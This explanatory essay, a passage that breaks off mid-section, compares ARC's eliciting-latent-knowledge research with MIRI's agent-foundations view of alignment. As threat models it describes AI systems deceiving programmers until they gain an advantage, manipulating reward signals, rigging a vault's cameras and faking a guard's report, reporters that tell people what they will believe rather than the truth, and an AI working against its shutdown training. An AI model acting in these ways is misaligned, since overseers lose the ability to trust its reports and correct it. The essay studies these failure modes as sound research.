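# Eliciting Latent Knowledge, Heuristic Arguments and MIRI's Hard Part of Alignment

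## ARC, MIRI and the claim that their problems have come together

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used the word more strictly in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argued that its builders can be confident of this only if they have a solid formal understanding of why it does. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of that understanding is achievable and whether it has to come before anyone builds such systems.

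Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that grew out of an institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for longer than almost any other group. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), also a non-profit, is much younger: Paul Christiano founded it, and it published its first technical report in December 2021. Its topic page on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, gives its aim as an alignment strategy that industry could adopt today and that would still work for future machine learning systems. (ARC also had an evaluations team, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities in 2023. That work is a separate matter from the theory discussed here.)

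"Machine learning" in this debate nearly always means a neural network that developers train by gradient descent. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which one can write together as θ. The developer chooses a loss function L(θ) that measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves it slightly in the direction that lowers it:

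θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of those slopes and η is the step size. The developer repeats this step a very large number of times. Nobody writes down the procedure the finished network follows. In the plain version of the method, the loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so two networks that give the same answers on those examples have the same loss, however differently they would behave on other inputs.

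### Theory first, or machine learning first

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory. One of their examples is an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have found that solution. They concluded that it is not enough to test a powerful system, even extensively, and then trust one's intuition about how it will behave elsewhere. They also wanted an exact account of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The second would have to wait until such systems existed, but work on the first could start at once.

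Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution using game trees and backtracking. Nobody can build the full tree, but without Shannon's description it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess heuristic. Following Shannon's example, most of Soares and Fallenstein's open problems concern idealised reasoners. They favoured problems that ordinary AI research seemed likely to leave unsolved and that it would be unsafe to hand over to an AI.

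Two of their problems matter most for ARC's later work. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI's world model correspond to a human concept, such as "diamond". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one lacks the computation to derive.

Christiano took a different approach, which in 2016 he called "prosaic" AI alignment. He supposed that developers would reach very capable AI with large neural networks and known training methods, and asked how to align it. His proposals at the time would train a system directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If this worked, a theory of ideal agents would add little. Such a theory might also not apply, because an axiomatic ideal may not usefully describe a trained network, and any approximation loose enough to fit the network could lose the properties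 that made the ideal attractive.

The chess analogy answers part of this for MIRI, since Shannon's game tree was useful even though it was never meant to be run. But it leaves open whether networks found by gradient descent relate to a theory of ideal reasoning the way chess programs relate to game trees. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has come before theory in many fields, but claimed that theory has to come first in safety-critical work.

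ARC and MIRI disagreed over which systems to theorise about, and when. The disagreement was not between theorists and experimenters, since ARC's own early work was almost entirely theoretical.

### Christiano at MIRI's workshops

The contrast looks less sharp given Christiano's work before ARC. In November 2012 he came to a week-long MIRI workshop with an idea about how a mathematical system might assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, recalled that the group spent the week proving that successive versions of the idea could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that looked as if it might work.

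The result was "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), posted on 22 March, lists the authors as Christiano (then at UC Berkeley), Yudkowsky (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (both Google). According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), Christiano had the original idea and presented the work at Harvard on 15 October 2013. Later that month, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser was asked what Christiano was doing and answered that he was developing the workshop's results further, according to a transcript from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

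Christiano alone wrote a second paper, "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics", in June 2014. MIRI announced it on 23 June in *New report* (2014), which describes him as a Berkeley student and a MIRI research associate. The paper offers an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and revising them in light of observations, which is a problem in logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein treated it as such in MIRI's agenda. They referred readers to it on how a reasoner with limited deductive ability could approximate ideal probabilities over mathematical statements, though they did not find its proposed starting probabilities fully satisfactory.

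Because of this history, any later resemblance between the two programmes is much weaker evidence that they have found a fundamental problem. It would be some evidence if the two groups had arrived at the same problem from opposite ends without contact. But ARC's founder spent part of 2012–14 working on one of MIRI's central problems at MIRI's workshops, and he knew the other one well. A resemblance could therefore come from the structure of alignment itself or from one researcher's long-standing interests, and one has to compare the problems to tell which.

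### Three links, and who has asserted them

The claim that ARC's and MIRI's problems have come together combines three claims, any one of which could be true without the others.

The first connects ontology identification with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it internally represents as true rather than what a human would believe. The best evidence for this connection comes from ARC itself. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) said that readers who think the problem important should give "significant epistemic credit to researchers at MIRI" for their much earlier interest in it. They considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they chose a new term because the differences in focus seemed large enough to need one. They also wanted a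 term that would mean more to people who think mainly about machine learning. They wrote of an older essay by Yudkowsky that "the underlying problem of ELK or ontology identification is the same", and that they differed from him only over which aspects to attack first. ARC was slightly more cautious when it announced the report, calling the core difficulty "closely related to ontology identification".

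Other readers also treated the two problems as one. A LessWrong discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, uses ELK's technical vocabulary under a version of MIRI's older name. This is slight evidence, but it fits with what ARC wrote. The first link is therefore documented, with one reservation. From the start, ARC asked for good answers only in fairly clear cases, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, while earlier discussions of ontology identification had often focused on edge cases and unfamiliar states of the world.

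The second link connects logical uncertainty with ARC's work on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a non-rigorous argument for a quantitative estimate, and further arguments can revise it. A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments and returns an estimate. ARC came to the subject through ELK. Near the end of the 2021 report, Christiano and his co-authors wrote that they were probably most excited about examining the "reasons" a model's answers are consistent with one another, and admitted that they could not say what a reason was. Eleven months later, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) were trying to formalise arguments about prime numbers and Boolean circuits, partly because they thought such arguments might capture why a statement is true.

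This looks like a return to Christiano's subject of 2014, though ARC's own statements are more guarded. The 2022 paper places formalisations of logical uncertainty among kinds of reasoning "distinct from heuristic arguments, but close enough to be worth distinguishing". One of its examples is logical induction, MIRI's algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. Christiano and colleagues thought such systems might help to clarify the standards for judging a heuristic estimator, but "do not constitute a good heuristic estimator themselves". In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) described the 2022 paper as, to their knowledge, the first in-depth attempt to formalise heuristic arguments. They would hardly have said this if they thought logical induction was already such an attempt.

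The purposes differ too. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, presents its algorithm as a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents that must reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction, and says it is not for practical use. The algorithm is theoretical, like Shannon's tree, whereas ARC hoped to apply its estimators to the behaviour of actual neural networks. On the second link, then, ARC has said that the two subjects are related but not the same, and any stronger claim needs further argument.

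The third link is a shared demand for guarantees that would hold even for very capable systems. It is the vaguest of the three, and the support for it is indirect. MIRI's agenda rejects reliance on testing and intuition. The ELK report objects that protecting against a deceptive plan by adding more and more sensors would be "at best an empirical contingency", and ARC wanted training strategies that work even in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues came closest to drawing the connection themselves in a footnote relating their method to Yudkowsky's 2015 essay on foreseeable difficulties, but most of the footnote is about differences. They cared more about the day-to-day process of producing research than about the underlying philosophy, and they were more willing to admit strange counterexamples. They also did not claim that their method was necessary for aligning powerful AI, whereas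 Soares and Fallenstein held that certain theoretical insights must come first.

"Guarantee" may also be too strong a word for what ARC went on to seek. Unlike a proof, which settles its question for good, a heuristic estimate is designed so that it can change completely when somebody notices a relationship the argument overlooked. If ARC and MIRI share a standard here, it is that one should be able to explain why a system will behave well, which is a looser demand than proof.

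None of these ARC and MIRI documents combines the three links into a single thesis. The ELK report came out before the work on heuristic arguments, and the related-work section of the 2022 paper discusses logical uncertainty without mentioning ontology identification. The full convergence claim is an outside interpretation of the two programmes and should not be attributed to either organisation.

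### The order of events

- November 2012 to June 2014. Christiano worked with Yudkowsky and others on probabilistic logic at MIRI's workshops, then wrote "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics" on his own.
- September 2016. MIRI researchers published logical induction.
- December 2021. ARC published the ELK report, its first.
- July 2022. Nate Soares of MIRI published his critique of ELK and other research plans, arguing that they miss the hard part of alignment.
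- November 2022. ARC published its first paper on heuristic arguments. Christiano's work at ARC stopped by April 2024, and others carried the research on.
- 2025. ARC's theoretical work came to centre on the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that an estimate derived from a computation's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling at equal cost. In November Eric Neyman posted a progress update under the title "Competing with sampling".
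- August 2026. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice-president of research.

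## MIRI's position: what the hard part of alignment is

Shortly before his July 2022 critique of other researchers' plans, Soares wrote an essay about the problem he thought those plans were missing. He said people were regularly surprised that he found the hard parts of alignment much more technical than moral. Working out how to aim an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at anything seemed harder to him than working out where to aim it.

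Soares did not think choosing a target was easy. He thought any attempt to write down the nature of goodness by hand would fail, but that one could specify a process for finding out what people value and aim the system at that. Even this seemed too ambitious to him for a first AGI, which people would probably deploy in a hurry. He preferred to aim it at a simple, limited goal that would end the period of acute danger, and to leave the larger questions for later. But all of these options require a way to aim the system. In his follow-up, he wrote that an AGI that predictably made diamond, or one that predictably told its operators the truth, would be an enormous advance. Either would show that people can keep a highly capable system directed at one thing they chose.

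He had lost hope because almost nobody seemed to be working on the central difficulties. He called it "flatly false" that he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He saw it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, except that people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with AGIs. He thought it silly to seek provable safety guarantees, and was happy to call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

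### The diamond maximiser

The usual illustration leaves out moral questions. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment, asks for a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an absurdly large but finite computer. To make the goal exact, the article defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program's score for a whole history of the universe is the total time (strictly, the spacetime interval) that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

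The goal is precise enough that nobody has to convey complicated human values to the machine, and there is enough computing power to ignore efficiency. The problem is still extremely hard, so the complexity of human values cannot be the only thing that makes alignment difficult.

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial also from Arbital, works through the difficulty, starting with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its sensory inputs and rewards, and acts to maximise its expected reward. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers know what a program's output means, because the output is a prediction of the webcam's next bits. The program may also contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but the designers do not know what format the model uses, so they have no general rule for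 reading off how many diamonds the modelled world contains.

They could define the goal on the webcam's images instead. AIXI would then build something that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejected reward signals for the same reason: a reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about, and it is part of an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. Punishing the agent for such attempts does not remove its incentive to make them. Soares and Fallenstein expected the agent to deceive and placate its programmers until it had a decisive advantage. The goal therefore has to refer to diamond itself, the physical material, and the agent needs some way to identify diamond in its own model of the world.

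Suppose the designers fix the format. In the tutorial's deliberately unrealistic example, they know about atoms but not nuclei. They allow the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function, which scores each outcome, counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others, so the goal now refers to things outside the agent.

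The real universe runs on quantum mechanics, however, and none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest classical universe that fits the agent's data from quantum experiments contains an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam's input. The agent will try to maximise diamond in the universe it believes exists outside this computer. Its behaviour is then hard to predict, and there is no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamond.

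A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would rewrite its utility function to match. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and says nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for it.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc, writing for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, had begun work on a similar problem, which he named an ontological crisis. When an agent replaces its model of the world, its old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

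He worked with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. The programmer has written a utility function U₀ on the states of the old model, and the agent now believes a new one. De Blanc looked for a translation φ that assigns to each new state s a probability for each old state t. The new utility function is then the average of the old scores under that translation:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t)

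To choose φ, he also defined a translation ψ in the other direction and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also lead it to expect similar sensory data. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables that say how action x changes the state in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables that say what the agent's sensors show in each state. De Blanc's program searched for the φ and ψ that make this sum as small as possible:

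Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave a score of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

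This is an easy case, because the agent can identify the goal with its sensors. Only one position in each model looks like the right-hand end, so requiring the models to agree about sensory data almost determines which position in one matches the goal in the other. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four positions, the same table would give a score of 1 to the fourth of the five and about 0.5 to the middle one. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the agent cannot tell from its observations whether the programmer would have wanted it. Diamond is harder still, since a webcam may be unable to distinguish a diamond from a good picture of one. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models, and hoped that it would encourage others to do better.

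Translating a goal can also raise questions of value that the original goal didn't cover. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the agent must decide whether it counts as carbon. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but a designer who had never heard of neutrons could not have specified that. The tutorial compares the case to disputes over whether a chimpanzee is a person, in which people used to valuing whole human minds have to decide about a mind with only some of the parts. An agent in doubt could ask its programmers, but if it identifies them as things made of carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find them either.

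*Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent to models in a rich causal language as a partial remedy. The most probable model might then already contain diamond as a natural category, which the designers could find by looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This fails if the language's only natural way to describe the world is to simulate some other program.

According to the tutorial, a realistic agent would face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because it would find more efficient ways to represent what it already knew. The same applies to a neural network, whose internal representations change throughout training. But unlike with de Blanc's agent, nobody wrote down the network's goal, so one has to ask whether training produced the intended goal before asking whether that goal can survive a change of model.

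### The sharp left turn

Soares thought that training would usually fail at this, and that the failure would appear suddenly. He summarised the problem as capabilities generalising further than alignment.

Soares expects that at some point one team's AI will start to generalise so far beyond its training data that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and becomes a threat to the whole world more or less on its own. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn". He thinks the AI will probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. The AI could make the transition by rewriting itself to become more intelligent, but Soares does not think it has to. Humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

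Soares claims that abilities transfer because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The lessons are the same because a simple logical structure lies behind them. He compares this to arithmetic, where the same few laws govern what happens whenever people pool their apples and share them out. He describes good reasoning as an attractor, meaning that systems that start in different places will drift towards it as they improve.

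Goals have no attractor of comparable strength pulling them towards what the developers wanted, because a system can apply the same reasoning skill to almost any objective. Soares calls the objective a free parameter. He adds that growing competence will undermine some of the developers' work. For example, a system will usually do better at whatever it is trying to achieve if it keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown has to compete with the system's own reasons to avoid it.

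Soares invents a company called OpenMind to show how this might look from inside a laboratory. OpenMind trains its AI in games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*. The AI also learns to answer moral dilemmas correctly, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that made the AI accept shutdown stops working, but the training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because it improved the AI's reasoning.

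The conclusion follows only if training fixes accurate reasoning more firmly than it fixes goals. One objection is that developers choose the training signal, which carries information about what they want as well as how to get it. Soares attributes a similar argument to Vivek Hebbar, but warns that he may have summarised it poorly. In his summary, if every training step makes the system slightly more capable and slightly more inclined towards the developers' objective, a good enough objective and enough training should deliver both. Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's capability gains come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do is recorded in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes.

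Much therefore depends on where a system's abilities will come from. Soares gives a reason to take his answer seriously but does little to establish it. When he introduces the sharp left turn, he says he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more copies of their genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors could not reason about genetic fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment those drives served fitness well enough. Humans later came to understand genetic fitness but did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. An observer who judged early humans by their behaviour would have thought them well aligned with natural selection, and would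 have been wrong about what they would do with more intelligence.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection shaped human goals only indirectly, by optimising the learning process and reward circuitry that people are born with. People's goals then developed from those and from their surroundings. If you know all three for a particular person, knowing about evolution doesn't help you predict what that person will value. Pope thought training an AI was much more like learning within a human lifetime, and that researchers should look there for evidence about how training affects values.

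This objection makes the analogy much weaker evidence about gradient descent. Contraception shows that a process which designs learners can fail to pass on its own criterion, but not that a learner will end up indifferent to what its own training rewarded. The objection is weaker if Soares is right about where an AGI's abilities come from. If a system acquires most of its knowledge and methods after gradient descent has finished, then gradient descent, much like evolution, has designed a learner and left it to develop. Soares also concedes that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training.

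Soares admits that the argument is hard to test in advance. He does not count a language model's skill at moral questions as much evidence either way, because he would expect a system to have that skill before the sharp left turn whether or not its goals would last. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say what those thresholds were and only hoped to recognise them. On this model, he judged that ELK mostly assumes the hard problem away, while John Wentworth at least tries to attack it with his work on natural abstractions, the idea that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful.

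### Why MIRI worked on foundations

MIRI's research programme predates the term "sharp left turn", and much of it seems to have little to do with diamonds or training. Soares and Fallenstein put realistic world-models and logical uncertainty among the foundations of the 2014 agenda because they thought nobody could yet state, even in principle, the problem a well-directed agent has to solve.

The existing theory starts with Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which receives a sequence of bits from a computable environment and must guess the next one. Hutter's AIXI extends this to an agent that also acts. Both stand outside the environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it is trying to model, and that world's physics carries out the agent's computations. A theory of real agents therefore has to specify which possible worlds contain the agent and what makes one of those worlds simpler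 than another. It also has to score the agent by what happens in the world rather than by what the agent observes. The score must be in terms of the things people care about, which brings back ontology identification. Together, these problems make up "realistic world-models".

An agent of this kind has logical uncertainty because it cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that sends a ball to one of two exits. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. In practice, the machine may be too complicated for that. An agent faces the same problem whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a program. Soares and Fallenstein thought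 a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty was probably necessary to describe agents inside their own worlds, and to say what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it will not in fact do.

In the full version of the diamond problem, the maximiser runs on a physical computer and may have to deal with other agents that can model it well, so Arbital lists logical uncertainty among the difficulties even though the problem assumes vast computing power. A simplified version puts the program on an idealised computer separate from the rest of the universe and removes the other agents. This version doesn't need a theory of logical uncertainty, which plausibly leaves ontology identification as the main difficulty.

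Soares and Fallenstein wanted this work to provide concepts for explaining why a practical method should work, as game trees had for chess programmers, rather than a part that engineers would install in an AI. They also gave an example about delegating work to a very intelligent system. People could ask it to develop better and better approximations to ideal Bayesian inference, because they already understand what that is. Without probability theory, they could only ask it to find "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble telling whether it had succeeded. Logical induction, the programme's best-known result on logical uncertainty, is part of this effort to clear up confusion.

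They also accepted that an AI might become powerful without any of this theory. Unsatisfactory methods of reasoning about alternatives seemed to them strong enough to support smarter-than-human systems, which might then systematically behave in undesirable ways. The theory therefore cannot be justified as a step towards building AI. Its value depends on whether it applies to the systems people build, which the chess analogy leaves open.

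### From alignment research to a global halt

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020, its main effort went into a different, more engineering-heavy set of research directions. In December 2020, Soares described this later work, not agent foundations, as having "largely failed". The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

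In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication, after concluding that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes MIRI as increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time.

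MIRI did not revise its account of the problem. In its January update, it still described most work in the field as either not addressing the core difficulties or assuming them away, and said its own progress had been small compared with what was needed. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, and her dissent appears in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted the agent foundations work to help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

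The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently, as MIRI (2024) reported in that month's newsletter. But in August, team member Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

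A year later, MIRI's fundraising appeal (2025) described a communications team and a governance team working to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. The appeal raised about $3.4 million, including matched donations, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That was little more than half of the $6 million target, but it was the best result of any MIRI fundraiser.

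MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), describes some of the work this now pays for: a daily news and commentary service called AI StopWatch, an op-ed calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and six papers by its Technical Governance Team for a workshop at a machine learning conference. The same team had drafted a sample international treaty in late 2025. It had also compared four ways of governing AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm.

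According to the MIRI strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think people should first enhance human intelligence, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced humans.

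## ARC's position: eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case

ARC started from a more hopeful view. In the December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues identified a problem that they believed contained much of the difficulty of alignment. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that it has a solution even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The report offers no solution. Most of it describes plausible training methods and, for each, a situation in which it would fail.

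Their main example also involves a diamond, but this one already exists, and the AI's job is to stop people from stealing it.

### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond using sensors and actuators, the devices that let software move things. Its owner can watch the diamond on camera but can't work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI to do it. The main part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then compares many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

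Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast. One sequence may keep the diamond on its pedestal while another lets a thief replace it with a fake. If the forecast footage is the same for both, people will like them equally. The owner could send a guard to look, but in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. The owner could also refuse to use any AI that chooses sequences nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues worried that such AIs might work so well that somebody would have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

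They wanted instead to use what the predictor has already computed. Suppose a thief rigs the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will still show a diamond. For the forecast to be right, something in the predictor's internal calculations must reflect the rigging, and that information is its latent knowledge. To extract this knowledge, developers add a second component, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. If people could ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room, and trust the answer, they could reject a bad plan without knowing how the camera was rigged.

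### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can always tell what happened, and train the reporter to give the same answers as people. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already understands the situation to some degree and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

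To look for a failure, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Given the footage so far and a sequence of actions, the predictor works out probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the footage. They assumed that people also use a Bayes net, but with different variables. They did not expect real networks to be so tidy. They used the Bayes net as a test case because they thought a good training method should not fail just because the predictor happens to reason in this simple way.

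One possible reporter, the direct translator, works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and picks the matching value. ARC described learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty.

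Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

A small example shows why training may not separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let s be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone. Let v be 1 if the footage shows a diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator answers according to s and the human simulator according to v. The people who label the training examples also have to go by v.

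| Diamond | Footage | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Gone | Diamond (rigged camera) | Yes | No | Yes |

The training set contains only the first two rows, because the weak AI cannot rig the camera without people noticing. In both rows v = s, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, and gradient descent might find either. The third row occurs only after training, when a stronger AI is running the vault. In that row, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe even though it has been stolen.

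Adding examples of the third kind makes things worse if the people labelling them are fooled, because training then favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If 10 of 1,000 examples are rigged, the human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator answers those 10 correctly and is marked wrong. Its measured error rate is the share of examples that people mislabelled.

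Christiano and colleagues thought several ways of dealing with such mistakes were promising. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, or train an AI critic to point out what the labellers might have missed. If the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably be good enough. The researchers concentrated on the case of perfect labels because training could produce the human simulator even then.

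### Proposals and the cases that defeat them

ARC's worst-case method is a game with two roles, and one person can play both. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which this training produces a bad reporter, and the builder can respond by showing that such a world is impossible or inconsistent. If the builder cannot, the proposal fails, however unlikely that world is.

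Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* gave an example of a breaker's story that contradicted itself. An AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. But the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. Christiano repaired the story by supposing that the AI reasons at a high level about some things but still uses a model that is lower-level than ours, or just alien to us. He couldn't find anything wrong with this version, so he treated it as a case that a training method must handle.

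One proposal is to use a better-informed evaluator, a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more careful observer who checks all hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, because it misses the operator's tricks only when the predictor has missed them too. It fails later, when a stronger AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

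The builder can then give people AI assistants that do science on their behalf until those people understand the transistors. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest and work well. They still thought the proposal could fail, because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. They compared training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with training a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources.

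ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the unaligned system. Within that limit, the assistants may never teach people everything the predictor knows. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible within the limit, and the vault's AI could exploit whatever that human still doesn't understand.

This counterexample depends on a claim about learning that nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues said that the builder could win by showing that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, and about as efficiently, but they did not see how to show it. The builder could also try to make the predictor use human concepts from the start. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, this might produce a worse predictor and leave its developers behind competitors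 who did not do the same. It could work if the predictor were only slightly worse and developers coordinated, but ARC wanted a solution that did not depend on those conditions.

**Penalising complexity.** In the announcement of a contest for new ideas, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC suspected that better data would not be enough. The loss would probably have to depend on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers. Developers could do this by adding a penalty R(r) to the reporter's question-answering loss L(r):

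total loss = L(r) + λR(r)

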